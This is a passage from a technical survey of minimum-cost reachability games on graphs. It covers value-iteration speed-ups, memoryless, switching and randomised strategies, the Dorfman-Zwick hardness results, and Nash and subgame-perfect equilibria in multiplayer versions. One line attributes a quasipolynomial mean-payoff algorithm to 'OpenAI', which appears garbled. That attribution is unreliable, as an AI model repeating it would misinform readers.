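The first is to solve the components one at a time, working backwards from the target. The values in a component depend only on that component and on those the token can enter from it, which the algorithm has already solved. The algorithm therefore doesn't waste rounds updating vertices whose successors are still far from their final values.

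The second speed-up skips numbers that cannot be values. When all values are finite, both sides have optimal strategies that together produce a path without repeated vertices. So the value of a vertex v is the cost of some path from v that leaves the component without repeating a vertex, plus the known value of the vertex where the path exits. The algorithm collects these sums in a set Sᵥ before it starts on the component. After each update, it lowers the number at v to the largest element of Sᵥ that is not above it.

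In the two-vertex example with W > 1, the candidates are −W and −1 for v₁, and −W and 0 for v₂. The algorithm starts from the largest candidates, (−1, 0). The first update gives −1 at both vertices, but −1 is not a candidate for v₂, so its number drops to −W. The second update gives −W at v₁ as well, so the algorithm takes two rounds instead of 2W + 1.

Collecting the candidates can be slow, since a component may contain exponentially many paths without repeated vertices. But if the number of different costs in each component is bounded by a constant, the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time, however large the costs are. The total of a path depends only on how often each cost occurs in it, so the number of possible totals is then polynomial in |V|.

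### What the prototype measured

Brihaye and colleagues implemented their algorithms as an add-on to PRISM-games. The running times they report are for a second algorithm, which solves *total-payoff games*. These games have no target, and the payoff is the lowest level to which the running total keeps returning. The second algorithm repeatedly runs the reachability algorithm as an inner loop, which raises the worst-case running time to O(|V|⁴|E|W²).

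The test graph has n layers of three vertices. Each layer combines the two-vertex example, which needs many inner rounds, with a similar game that needs many outer ones.

| W | n | Time without speed-ups | Time with speed-ups | Inner rounds without | Inner rounds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.52 s | 0.01 s | 12,603 | 1,404 |
| 50 | 500 | 9.83 s | 0.42 s | 53,003 | 7,004 |
| 200 | 100 | 2.96 s | 0.02 s | 80,103 | 1,404 |
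| 200 | 500 | 45.64 s | 0.47 s | 240,503 | 7,004 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 536 s | 2.37 s | 1,251,003 | 14,004 |

In the largest test, the speed-ups cut the time from 536 seconds to 2.37. With them, the number of rounds depends only on n and no longer on W, and each round is faster because it updates a single component. But this graph suits the speed-ups unusually well, since it has only five different costs and splits into small components. On a graph that forms one large component with many different costs, the first speed-up would help very little and the second might take too long to prepare.

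### Games without cycles of total zero

Solving the components separately takes polynomial time for divergent games, whatever the costs are. Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and Reynier (2017), in *Optimal Reachability in Divergent Weighted Timed Games*, call a game *divergent* if none of its cycles has a total cost of 0. All cycles in the same component then have the same sign, because combining a positive and a negative cycle in the right proportions, with the paths that link them, would give a cycle with a total cost of 0.

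In a component with positive cycles, value iteration starting from infinity converges in at most as many rounds as the component has vertices. This is consistent with the results for non-negative costs, because Gallai's technique can remove negative costs when no cycle has a negative total cost.

In a component with negative cycles, the minimiser gains by repeating them and can still head for the target later if no vertex has value +∞. A value is finite only if the maximiser can force the token out of the component. The vertices from which it can do so form an attractor for the maximiser, which is easy to compute, and all others have value −∞. For the vertices in the attractor, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues start value iteration from −∞ instead of +∞. Swapping the two players and reversing the sign of every cost turns the component into one with positive cycles, so the same bound on the number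 of rounds applies.

The two-vertex example is divergent, since its only cycle has a total cost of −1. Starting from (−∞, −∞), the first round gives (−W, −∞) and the second gives (−W, −W). The earlier computation took 2W rounds because it started from above. Starting from below is not safe in general, as the zero-cost cycle in the previous section showed, but a program can test whether a game is divergent in polynomial time before choosing where to start.

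## How is an optimal strategy obtained for each side?

The equations for the values suggest which edge each side should take at each of its vertices. Call an edge v → u *tight* if x(v) = w(v, u) + x(u). A tight edge attains the minimum or maximum in the equation for v, so every vertex of finite value except the target has at least one. If all values are finite, the maximiser plays optimally by always taking a tight edge. The same rule works for the minimiser if every cost is positive. If some cycles have a total cost of zero, the minimiser has to choose carefully among its tight edges, and if some have a negative total, it may also need memory.

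### Positive costs

Suppose the minimiser always takes a tight edge, and consider the sum of the running total and the value of the current vertex. At the starting vertex v, this sum is x(v). The minimiser's tight edges leave it unchanged, and the maximiser's moves cannot raise it because the value of a maximiser vertex is the highest result that any of its edges gives. The sum therefore never exceeds x(v). If every cost is at least 1, the running total grows by at least 1 per move, so the token reaches the target within x(v) moves. The target has value 0, so the total cost is at most x(v).

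If the maximiser always takes a tight edge, the same sum never falls. The total is then at least x(v) if the token reaches the target, and infinite if it doesn't. This half of the argument works for costs of any sign.

At a vertex of value +∞, the maximiser takes any edge to another such vertex. The minimiser cannot leave this region, so its choices there make no difference.

In the three-player example, the values from the earlier section give these strategies:

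| Coalition game of | Minimiser's choice | Maximiser's choices |
|---|---|---|
| player 1 | a → t | b → c, c → a |
| player 2 | b → t | a → b, c → a |
| player 3 | c → t | a → b, b → c |

No vertex has two tight edges, so these are the only memoryless strategies that are optimal from every vertex. Each member of the coalition needs no memory, only its own row of instructions and the token's current position.

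When a vertex has several tight edges, they all give the same guarantee, but one may be better in practice. Suppose the minimiser can move to the target at a cost of 4, or move at a cost of 1 to a maximiser vertex from which the token reaches the target at a cost of either 1 or 3. Both choices guarantee a total of at most 4, but the second costs only 2 if the maximiser chooses the lower cost. Muvvala and colleagues say that one strategy weakly dominates another if it never costs more and sometimes costs less. They look for strategies that guarantee arrival wherever possible and that no other strategy weakly dominates. Such strategies always exist, but they may need memory even when no cost is negative.

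### The trap of zero-cost cycles

Suppose the minimiser owns two vertices, u and v. Edges of cost 0 lead from u to v and from v to u, and u also has an edge of cost 3 to t. Both vertices have value 3. At u, the edge to t gives 3 + 0 and the edge to v gives 0 + 3, so both are tight. But if the minimiser always goes from u to v, the token circles forever and the cost is infinite. A program that takes the first tight edge it finds can choose the edge to v even though all its values are correct.

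The earlier proof fails here because the running total no longer has to grow. The same problem can arise without zero-cost edges. *Reaching Your Goal Optimally by Playing at Random with no Memory* (Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier, 2020) gives an example with a cycle whose two edges cost −1 and 1.

The algorithms that compute the values also produce the information needed to avoid the trap. Dijkstra's algorithm settles u at 3 before it settles v, and u got that value from its edge to t. If the minimiser always uses the edge that gave a vertex its final value, it always moves to a vertex that the algorithm settled earlier. The maximiser also has to move to a vertex settled earlier, because the algorithm settles a maximiser vertex of finite value only after all its successors. The token therefore reaches the target in at most n − 1 moves on a graph with n vertices.

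In value iteration, the number at u falls to 3 in round 1, while the number at v is still infinite. The program should record the edge that produced this number, here the edge to t, and replace it only if the number at u falls further. The number at v falls to 3 in round 2, so the edge to v ties with the edge to t in round 3. The program keeps the edge to t because the number at u is still 3.

Another method works from the values alone if they are all finite whole numbers. It removes both sides' non-tight edges and computes the attractor of t in the remaining graph. The minimiser then moves from each of its vertices along a tight edge to a vertex that joined the attractor earlier. In the example, u joins in round 1 and v in round 2, so the minimiser moves from u to t.

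Every vertex joins this attractor. If some did not, the maximiser could keep the token among them along tight edges, and the minimiser could escape only by an edge that isn't tight. Such an edge makes the final cost at least 1 higher than the value. The maximiser could therefore force a cost above the value, which is impossible.

### Negative costs and the maximiser

The maximiser still has a memoryless optimal strategy when some costs are negative, because the argument that the sum never falls does not depend on the signs of the costs. At a vertex of value −∞, all the maximiser's moves are equally bad. In the two-vertex example of the previous section, the maximiser's edge from v₁ to t gives −W and its edge to v₂ gives −1 − W, so it moves to t.

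A program should read the maximiser's choices off the final values. The pseudocode in the appendix of Brihaye and colleagues' paper instead records a choice during the run whenever a vertex's number changes, and that choice can be wrong after a tie. Suppose a maximiser vertex m has edges of cost 0 to two minimiser vertices, p and q, which both have the number 5 after round 1. In round 2, m gets the number 5 and the program may record p. In the same round, a lower-cost route reduces p's number to 4. The number at m stays at 5 because of q, so the program never replaces p, although moving to p now gives only 4. The paper's proof is not affected, since it defines the strategy by the final values.

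### Why the minimiser may need memory

At v₂ in the same example, the minimiser's only tight edge leads to v₁. If the minimiser always takes this edge, the maximiser can keep returning the token to v₂, and the cost is infinite. If the minimiser always moves from v₂ to t, the cost from v₂ is 0, so no memoryless strategy guarantees the value −W. The counting strategy from the previous section does, because it takes the edge to t only after the running total has fallen to −W or below.

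Brihaye and colleagues generalise this to a *step-indexed strategy*, which uses all the lists from value iteration, not just the last. Let k be the number of rounds after which the numbers stop changing. The minimiser sets itself a deadline of k moves. With i moves left at vertex v, it chooses the edge v → u with the lowest w(v, u) + xⁱ⁻¹(u), because i − 1 moves will remain after this one. By induction on i, this guarantees a cost of at most xⁱ(v) from v. At the start i = k, so the guaranteed cost is at most xᵏ(v), which is the value.

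For W = 3, the numbers stop changing after k = 7 rounds. If the token starts at v₂ and the maximiser always returns it, the minimiser chooses as follows:

| Moves left at v₂ | Result of moving to v₁ | Result of moving to t | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | 0 | v₁ |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | v₁ |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | v₁ |
| 1 | ∞ | 0 | t |

This is the counting strategy. Its drawback is that the minimiser needs a separate set of instructions for every round, and the number of rounds can grow in proportion to W. Brihaye and colleagues consider it impractical for real controllers and propose an alternative that needs only two sets of instructions and a counter.

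### Switching strategies

A *switching strategy* consists of two memoryless strategies, σ₁ and σ₂, and a rule for changing from σ₁ to σ₂. The second strategy, σ₂, follows the attractor of t and so arrives within |V| − 1 moves, whatever this costs. The first, σ₁, must have two properties when all values are finite:

- every path that follows σ₁ and reaches t costs at most the value of its starting vertex;
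- every cycle that follows σ₁ has a negative total.

Given these properties, the maximiser can either let the token reach t at an acceptable cost or keep it moving in cycles, which lowers the running total. Once the total is low enough, the minimiser switches to σ₂ to reach t.

The attractor in the graph of tight edges gives a suitable σ₁. The minimiser's moves are tight, so the sum of the running total and the current value never rises, which proves the first property. For the second, every tight edge that can be taken under σ₁ leads to a vertex that joined the attractor earlier, so a cycle must contain an edge that isn't tight. Only the maximiser takes such edges, and each lowers the sum by at least 1. The value is the same at the start and end of the cycle, so the running total must have fallen.

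Brihaye and colleagues get σ₁ from value iteration by recording, at each minimiser vertex, the edge that first produced its final value. They prove that every cycle that can occur under σ₁ is then negative. If the game has no negative cycles, the token therefore cannot circle under σ₁, so the minimiser avoids the zero-cost trap and never has to switch.

The minimiser can use the running total to decide when to switch to σ₂. It switches as soon as this total plus the highest possible cost of following σ₂ from the current vertex is at most the value of the starting vertex. In the two-vertex example, this rule gives the counting strategy again.

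Monmege and colleagues use a rule that counts moves instead. To guarantee a cost of at most −n or the value, whichever is higher, the minimiser switches after about (2W(|V| − 1) + n)|V| + 1 moves. By then, the path contains at least 2W(|V| − 1) + n cycles, each of which lowers the total by at least 1. The rest of the path and the final walk to t together add at most 2W(|V| − 1). For the two-vertex example with W = 10, the bound is 151 moves, whereas the counting strategy needs at most 21 from v₂. Besides the two sets of instructions, either rule requires only one number, whose length in digits is polynomial in the size of the input.

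At a vertex of value −∞, the minimiser has no optimal strategy, because every play that reaches t has a finite cost. It can still guarantee a cost below any threshold by following a strategy σ₁ that stays on negative cycles for long enough, then switching to a strategy that reaches t. Once the vertices of value +∞ have been removed, σ₁ can be an optimal memoryless strategy for the mean-payoff game on the same graph.

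Some games with negative cycles don't require memory, and Monmege and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for this when all values are finite. A memoryless strategy that guarantees arrival never repeats a vertex, so it arrives within |V| − 1 moves. If such a strategy is optimal, a deadline of |V| − 1 moves does not worsen the minimiser's result, and value iteration must finish within |V| − 1 rounds. The test runs |V| rounds and checks whether the numbers have stopped changing. It then removes the minimiser's edges that aren't tight, keeps all the maximiser's edges, and checks whether the minimiser can still force the token into t. If so, the attractor gives a memoryless optimal strategy. The two-vertex example fails the test because its numbers after two rounds are (−1, 0), not (−W, −W).

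### Replacing memory with randomness

The minimiser can also avoid keeping a counter by choosing its moves at random. Monmege and colleagues prove that memoryless randomised strategies achieve the same values as strategies with memory, if they are measured by *expected cost*, the average cost over all random choices, weighted by probability.

In the two-vertex example with W = 10, let the minimiser move from v₂ to v₁ with probability p and to t with probability 1 − p. If p is below 0.9, the maximiser does best by always returning the token to v₂, which gives an expected cost of −p/(1 − p) from v₂. If p is at least 0.9, the maximiser does best by moving to t immediately, which gives −10p. With p = 0.99, the expected cost is −9.9. The minimiser can bring the expected cost arbitrarily close to −10 but cannot achieve exactly −10, because with p = 1 the token might never reach t.

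In the general construction, the minimiser follows σ₁ with probability p and σ₂ with probability 1 − p in each strongly connected component that has a negative cycle. In the other components, it always follows σ₁. Mixing the two strategies can create cycles with a positive total, but each of these contains at least one move that the minimiser makes with probability 1 − p, so they are rare when p is close to 1.

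The proof's general formula can require p to be much closer to 1 than necessary, which is a practical weakness. In the example, p = 0.99 is enough to bring the expected cost within 0.1 of the optimum, but the formula requires p to be at least 0.999999999999999994. At that value, a maximiser who always returned the token would keep it circling more than 10¹⁷ times on average.

The randomised strategy also gives a weaker guarantee than the counting strategy, which costs at most −10 in every play. With p = 0.99, the minimiser moves straight from v₂ to t in one play out of a hundred, at a cost of 0. Randomness is a good substitute for counting if the game is played many times and only the average matters, but not if each play has to stay below a limit.

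Monmege and colleagues show that whenever a memoryless randomised strategy is optimal, some memoryless deterministic strategy is too, so randomness never removes the need for memory when exact optimality is required. Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier (2021) prove in *Playing Stochastically in Weighted Timed Games to Emulate Memory* that letting both sides combine memory and randomness does not change the values. They also extend the exchange of memory for randomness to divergent games with clocks. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a similar exchange in a game without costs, where a player needs memory to win if its choices are deterministic, but can win with probability one without memory if it chooses at random.

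### Checking a strategy

Checking a memoryless strategy is much easier than finding one, because fixing it leaves a problem with only one player.

To check a strategy for the minimiser, a program deletes the minimiser's other edges and finds the highest-cost play left to the maximiser. If the maximiser can reach a cycle outside the target, it can stay there forever, which makes the cost infinite even if the cycle's total is negative. Otherwise no path repeats a vertex, and the program can find the highest-cost path to t in one pass over the edges. The cost of that path is the exact value the minimiser's strategy guarantees. In the zero-cost example, this check exposes the mistake because the remaining graph contains the cycle through u and v, so the result is infinity instead of 3.

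Fixing a strategy for the maximiser leaves the minimiser with an ordinary shortest-path problem, which standard algorithms solve.

If the two checks give the same number at a vertex, that number is the vertex's value and both strategies are optimal there, no matter how they were computed. In player 1's game, fixing a → t makes b → c → a → t the highest-cost path from b, with a cost of 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. Fixing the coalition's choices b → c and c → a gives player 1 a lowest-cost path from b that also has cost 8. The value of b is therefore 8.

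A switching strategy is harder to check directly, because the position of the token no longer determines the next move. But it is enough to check the two properties of σ₁ and confirm that σ₂ always reaches the target. After the minimiser's edges that σ₁ doesn't use are deleted, σ₁ has both properties if x(v) ≥ w(v, u) + x(u) on every remaining edge v → u and the edges where equality holds contain no cycle outside the target.

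### Can strategies be hard to find when the values are known?

For mean-payoff games, the answer is yes, unless there is a polynomial-time algorithm for solving them from scratch. Dorfman and Zwick prove that the following tasks are equivalent, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all:

- finding the values and an optimal strategy for each player;
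- finding the optimal strategies when the values are known;
- finding the optimal strategies when every value is known to be 0;
- finding one player's optimal strategy when the other's is known.

The values help so little because the mean-payoff equations for them don't include edge costs. The equations only set each vertex's value to the lowest or highest value among its successors, depending on who owns the vertex. If all values are 0, every edge satisfies the equations.

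Dorfman and Zwick show how to embed any mean-payoff game in one whose values are all 0. They first let the maximiser jump to any vertex for a very large penalty. A single jump doesn't affect a long-run average, so every vertex then has the highest value μ of the original game. They then copy this game with the players' roles and the signs of all costs reversed, so every value in the copy is −μ. In the combined game, the players alternate between the two versions, and the average is 0 for any μ. An algorithm that finds optimal strategies for games of value 0 can then be run a polynomial number of times, on this game and smaller versions of it, to recover μ and optimal strategies for the original game.

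Knowing one player's optimal strategy doesn't help find the other's. Finding a best reply to it is a one-player problem, but that reply need not be optimal itself. Dorfman and Zwick also show that the known strategy can give no information about the other player's. Take a game in which all values are 0 and give the minimiser an exit of cost 0 at each of its vertices, after which nothing more happens. Leaving immediately is then optimal for the minimiser, and knowing this doesn't help find an optimal strategy for the maximiser.

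Finding an optimal strategy is easy if one also knows suitable *potentials*, which are numbers b(v) that satisfy b(v) = c − g + b(u) along the best edges v → u, where c is the edge's cost and g is the mean-payoff value. Potentials measure how good a vertex is beyond its long-run average, and a program can use them to choose the right edge at each vertex separately.

Finite values in minimum-cost reachability games already serve as potentials, because their equations include the edge costs. Dorfman and Zwick's result therefore doesn't make strategies hard to extract when all values are finite. The attractor in the graph of tight edges gives σ₁ in time proportional to the number of edges, and the ordinary attractor gives σ₂. Computing the values takes most of the time.

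An optimal memoryless strategy for the maximiser is just as useful in this case. The shortest-path calculation that finds the minimiser's best reply to it also gives the values, and from these the minimiser can construct σ₁ and σ₂. The best reply itself may be a bad strategy for the minimiser. In the two-vertex example, the best reply to a maximiser who always moves to t is always to move from v₂ to v₁, which fails against a maximiser who returns the token.

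A polynomial-time method for finding σ₁ at vertices of value −∞ would solve all mean-payoff games in polynomial time. Suppose a mean-payoff game has whole-number costs and every value is 0. If we multiply each cost by |V| + 1 and then subtract 1, a cycle without repeated vertices has a negative total exactly when its original total was 0 or less. We then turn this game into a minimum-cost reachability game as in the previous section. Every vertex except the target has value −∞, so the values again don't help find σ₁. But a σ₁ that makes every cycle negative is an optimal strategy for the minimiser in the original mean-payoff game, and reversing the roles and signs gives one for the maximiser. With OpenAI's algorithm for mean-payoff games, finding σ₁ at vertices of value −∞ takes quasipolynomial time.

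## What happens when every player plays its own coalition-game strategy?

In the triangle, each player's optimal strategy in its own coalition game is to end the game as soon as it holds the token. If all three play this way from a, player 1 moves straight to t and the costs are (6, 2, 2). No player's cost exceeds 6, the value of a in each player's coalition game. The same bound holds in any game where every player has an optimal strategy in its own coalition game, because such a strategy keeps the player's cost at or below the value whatever the others do.

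But player 1 would have paid 1 + 2 = 3 if it had passed the token to b, where player 2 would have ended the game. The three strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can do better by changing only its own. The same is true from the other starting vertices. From b, player 2 pays 5, but it would pay only 2 if it passed the token to c, where player 3 would end the game. From c, player 3 pays 4, but it would pay 3 if it passed the token to a.

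### Threats

Coalition games still lead to equilibria if the players also use the maximiser's strategies. The players agree on a play and follow it. If one of them deviates, all the others switch to the coalition's optimal strategy against that player for the rest of the game.

Suppose the players in the triangle agree on a → t, and players 2 and 3 threaten to pass the token on every time they get it if player 1 moves to b instead. Moving to b would then raise player 1's cost from 6 to at least 9. Players 2 and 3 never move in the agreed play, so they cannot deviate from it. Therefore, a → t is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

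### Which plays can threats hold together?

When no cost is negative, a play can result from a Nash equilibrium if and only if it meets the following condition for every player i. At each of player i's vertices v that the play visits before reaching player i's target, player i's remaining cost must not exceed the value of v in player i's coalition game. If the play never reaches the target, the remaining cost is infinite, so all of player i's vertices on the play must have infinite value. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* proves this for games in which every edge costs 1, and Main proves it for non-negative whole-number costs that may differ between players.

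To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a play violates it at a vertex v of player i. Player i can follow the play to v and then switch to its optimal strategy. Its cost from v is then at most the value of v, which is less than its cost from v if it continued along the play. The play is therefore not an equilibrium outcome, whatever strategies the other players use.

Suppose a play passes the test, and player i leaves it at v by moving to u. The others then play optimally against player i, so player i's cost from v onwards is at least w(v, u) + x(u), where x is the value in player i's coalition game. Since x(v) is the minimum of these sums over all edges from v, the deviation costs at least x(v). The agreed play costs player i at most x(v) from v onwards, so player i gains nothing by leaving it. Vertices after the target don't matter, because player i's cost can no longer change.

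Main extends the test to infinite graphs by also requiring that a player who never reaches its target cannot force reaching it from any vertex of the play. This is needed because a vertex can have infinite value even though the minimiser can always reach the target from it, as in Main's example from the first section.

Three plays from a end the game before the token has gone all the way round the triangle. This table compares each player's remaining cost at its own vertex with the value there:

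| Play | Costs | Player 1 at a | Player 2 at b | Player 3 at c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → t | (6, 2, 2) | 6 ≤ 6 | – | – |
| a → b → t | (3, 6, 2) | 3 ≤ 6 | 5 ≤ 5 | – |
| a → b → c → t | (5, 3, 6) | 5 ≤ 6 | 2 ≤ 5 | 4 ≤ 4 |

All three plays pass, and no other play from a does. In any longer play that reaches t, the player who ends the game has held the token before. At that earlier visit, its remaining cost was at least 3 above the value, which is the cost of ending the game there. A play in which the token circles forever also fails, because the remaining costs are infinite and the values are finite.

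The value is an upper bound on a player's cost in any equilibrium, as well as the cost the player can guarantee against hostile opponents. If a player's cost in an equilibrium exceeded the value of the starting vertex, that player would switch from the start to the strategy that guarantees the value. In the triangle, this bound is 6 for every player, and in each of the three equilibrium plays the player who ends the game has a cost of exactly 6.

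### Does an equilibrium always exist?

When no cost is negative, every player has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex. If all players follow these strategies, each player's remaining cost is at most the value at every vertex along the way, so the resulting play passes the test. The existence theorem of Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe uses this idea. Each player follows its own optimal strategy and joins the coalition against the first player who deviates. The theorem also covers games in which some players want to reach a target at low cost and others want a low long-run average cost.

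Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril (2012) had already proved in *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* that equilibria exist when each edge has a separate non-negative cost for each player. According to Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe, the strategies from that line of work need memory at least exponential in the size of the game. Their own strategies need at most |V| + n memory states for n players, which is 4 + 3 = 7 in the triangle.

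Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe state their result for arbitrary real costs, but it relies on memoryless optimal strategies, which the minimiser may not have when some costs are negative. A symmetric version of the two-vertex game shows that the result can then fail. Player 1 owns v₂ and player 2 owns v₁, and each can pass the token to the other or end the game by moving to t. Each player incurs a cost of 0 for its own moves, −1 each time the other player passes, and −3 if the other player ends the game.

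Both players have the value −3 at both vertices, by the counting strategy described earlier. The player who ends the game has a cost of 0 from that point on, but could have guaranteed −3 by starting the counting strategy instead. If neither player ends the game, both have infinite cost, and either could do better by ending it. In every play, then, some player could lower its cost by deviating, so the game has no Nash equilibrium, even though all its values are finite.

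### Equilibria can be wasteful

A Nash equilibrium may leave a player worse off without helping anyone. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* gives a two-player example where each step costs 1. Player 2 moves first and can either reach a target of its own in three steps or take one step to a vertex where player 1 chooses. From there, player 1 can take two steps to a target that both players share, or one step to a target that is only player 1's.

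If player 2 hands over the token and player 1 heads for the shared target, each has a cost of 3. This play fails the test because at one vertex player 1's remaining cost is 2, but player 1's value there is 1. Player 1 would go to its own target instead, and player 2 would then need six steps in total. So player 2 visits its own target first and hands over the token afterwards. The costs in this equilibrium are (6, 3), so player 1's cost is twice what it is in the cooperative play and player 2's is the same. For every equilibrium in this game, some other play lowers one player's cost without raising the other's.

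The same paper gives a more positive result for strongly connected graphs, where every vertex can reach every other. With unit costs, a game on such a graph always has an equilibrium in which every player reaches a target, provided that each player has one. The same game may also have equilibria in which no player reaches a target.

### How much must the players remember?

Players may need memory even to carry out the agreed play. In an example by Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril, player 1 owns vertex A and wants to reach C, while player 2 owns B and wants to reach D. From A, player 1 can move the token to B or to D, and from D it returns to A. From B, player 2 can move it to C or back to A.

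In one equilibrium, player 1 first visits D and then goes through B to C, so the costs are (4, 1). Player 1 could reach C in two steps if player 2 cooperated immediately, but player 2 sends the token to C only after the token has visited D. Both players need memory, because player 1 has to leave A by different edges on its first two visits and player 2's choice at B depends on whether the token has been to D.

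A player can implement a threat directly by remembering the whole agreed play and, after a deviation, who deviated, but the memory this needs grows with the length of the play. Main gives a bound that depends only on the number of players. If all n players use the same non-negative whole-number weights, then for any Nash equilibrium there is another in which the same players reach their targets, no player's cost is higher, and each strategy has at most n² + 2n memory states. For three players this is 15 states, even on an infinite graph.

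The construction cuts the agreed play into segments, ending one each time a player first reaches a target. It removes repeated vertices from each segment and minimizes its cost using only the vertices it already contains. The players remember which segment they are in and who moved last. If a player deviates but the token stays on the current segment's vertices, the others continue along the segment from wherever the token is, without punishing the deviation. If the token leaves these vertices, the player who moved last must have deviated, and the others punish that player for the rest of the game.

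Ignoring the smaller deviations is safe because no other route through the same vertices has a lower cost. This argument holds only when the players share weights, since the lowest-cost segment for one player may not be the lowest-cost segment for another. Main's bound therefore doesn't apply to the triangle, where the players' costs differ.

### Finding an equilibrium with acceptable costs

A designer usually wants an equilibrium in which each player i's cost is at most a given bound yᵢ. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for unit costs. A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one.

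The checking part uses the value test. If a play contains a cycle during which no new player reaches its target, removing the cycle raises nobody's cost and preserves the test. Once all such cycles are removed, the play can start repeating after the last player to arrive reaches its target. It is therefore enough to consider plays made of an initial path and a repeated loop, with at most (n + 1)|V| steps in total. An algorithm can guess such a play, add up the costs and compare them with the bounds, then solve the n coalition games and apply the test.

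Choosing the play is the hard part, because the order in which it visits the targets affects every player's cost. Deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which at least a given number of players reach their targets, at a limited total cost, is also NP-complete. Some other games are harder. Brice proves in a doctoral thesis that for *energy games*, where each player wants to keep a running total from becoming negative, no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is an equilibrium that meets given bounds.

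### Threats that nobody would carry out

The test accepts non-credible threats, which would hurt the players who carried them out. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) gives a small example, which works the same way with a cost of 1 per step. Player 1 owns vertex a and can stay there or move to b. Player 2 owns b and can stay there or move to c, the target of both. If both move on, player 1's cost from a is 2 and player 2's cost from b is 1.

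In player 1's coalition game, player 2 would stay at b forever, so a has infinite value. The play in which player 1 never leaves a therefore passes the test, and neither player arrives. This equilibrium depends on player 2's threat to stay at b, which would give player 2 a cost of infinity instead of 1.

A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules this out. Its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that occur only if a player deviates. In the example, player 2 must move to c once the token is on b. Player 1 can rely on this, so it moves to b and both arrive.

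The triangle doesn't need empty threats. Suppose one player always ends the game when it gets the token, and the other two always pass. The table shows each player's cost from its own vertex if it ends the game there or passes, with the other two strategies fixed:

| Who ends the game | Play from a | Player 1 at a: end / pass | Player 2 at b: end / pass | Player 3 at c: end / pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
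| player 1 | a → t | **6** / 9 | 5 / **4** | 4 / **3** |
| player 2 | a → b → t | 6 / **3** | **5** / 8 | 4 / **3** |
| player 3 | a → b → c → t | 6 / **5** | 5 / **2** | **4** / 7 |

Each player's prescribed choice, in bold, has the lower cost for that player. The strategies are memoryless, so the comparison is the same after every history, and all three plays result from subgame-perfect equilibria. The two players who pass are following the coalition's optimal strategy against the third, but here passing is also in their own interest.

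A different refinement, the *secure equilibrium*, lies between ordinary self-interest and the hostility of a coalition game. With two players, each minimises its own cost and, if two outcomes cost it the same, prefers the one that costs the other player more. Brihaye, Bruyère and De Pril prove that two-player games with unit costs always have a secure equilibrium with finite memory. However, their example with the vertices A to D has no secure equilibrium in which both players reach their targets. The equilibrium with costs (4, 1) is not secure because player 2 has already reached D when the token comes to B, so it can keep player 1 away from C at no cost to itself.

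### Computing subgame-perfect equilibria

Games with unit costs always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but deciding whether one meets given cost bounds is harder than for Nash equilibria. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games* that the problem is PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with polynomial memory, though this may take exponential time, and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory.

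Their algorithm replaces the values in the test with stricter limits. The limit at a vertex is the highest cost that its owner will accept from there. The first limits are the coalition-game values. Each new limit is the cost that the owner can secure if the others only make threats compatible with the current limits, and the calculation repeats until the limits stop changing. In Brice's example, the limits start at infinity for vertex a and 1 for vertex b. A limit of 1 at b means player 2 will move straight to c, so player 1 can secure a cost of 2 from a. The limit at a falls to 2, and staying at a forever no longer passes the test.

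In larger games, the limits also depend on which players have already reached their targets, because later moves can't change those players' costs. The algorithm therefore works on a larger graph whose vertices also record the set of players who have arrived, and with n players there can be 2ⁿ such sets. The known memory bound for the strategies is also exponential, whereas a Nash equilibrium with the same cost bounds needs only about (n + 1)|V| memory states.

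Brice uses a *negotiation function*, which turns one set of limits into the next, to describe the same kind of repeated tightening for a broad class of games. The 2026 paper adapts it to a weaker form of subgame perfection, in which players consider only deviations that change finitely many of their decisions. For mean-payoff games, deciding whether such an equilibrium meets given bounds is NP-complete. For reachability costs, the problem remains PSPACE-complete, and the weaker and ordinary forms coincide when every edge costs 1.

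More general methods need more computation. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) covers preferences that sort plays into finitely many classes, each recognisable by a finite automaton. Deciding whether a suitable subgame-perfect equilibrium exists is EXPTIME-complete even with two players, so any algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Step counts without an upper limit don't fit into finitely many classes, so cost reachability still needs its own algorithm.

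Equilibria can be much simpler when players care only about reaching their targets, not about the cost. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) prove in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* that such games always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a memoryless strategy, possibly with random choices. Their algorithm constructs such an equilibrium in polynomial time, using randomness where a deterministic strategy would need memory to keep visiting all vertices of some part of the graph.

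These strategies do not necessarily form an equilibrium when players also want to minimize cost. A player who is sure to arrive has no reason to change its route if only arrival matters, but if cost matters too, it would switch to a shorter one.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

An equilibrium strategy is a good choice only if the other players follow the same equilibrium. In the triangle, player 1 does best with a → b → t, where its cost is 3. Player 2 prefers a → t, where its cost is 2. Player 3's cost is 2 in either case, but 6 if it ends the game itself. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to end the game, while players 2 and 3 both expect player 1 to do so. Each of them follows a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but all three pass and the token circles forever. With its coalition-game strategy, player 1 would have had a cost of 6, and it would not have needed to know which equilibrium the others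 were following.

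## How are the games solved when moves have random outcomes?

When moves have random outcomes, a player can usually guarantee only an expected cost, the average over all random outcomes, rather than the cost of every play. The equations for the values barely change, but value iteration needs a new starting point. If it starts from infinity, the values may stay infinite, and if it starts from zero, they may settle below the true values. Chen and colleagues solve both problems by starting from a finite upper bound, which they compute from a slightly altered game.

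### Stochastic multi-player games

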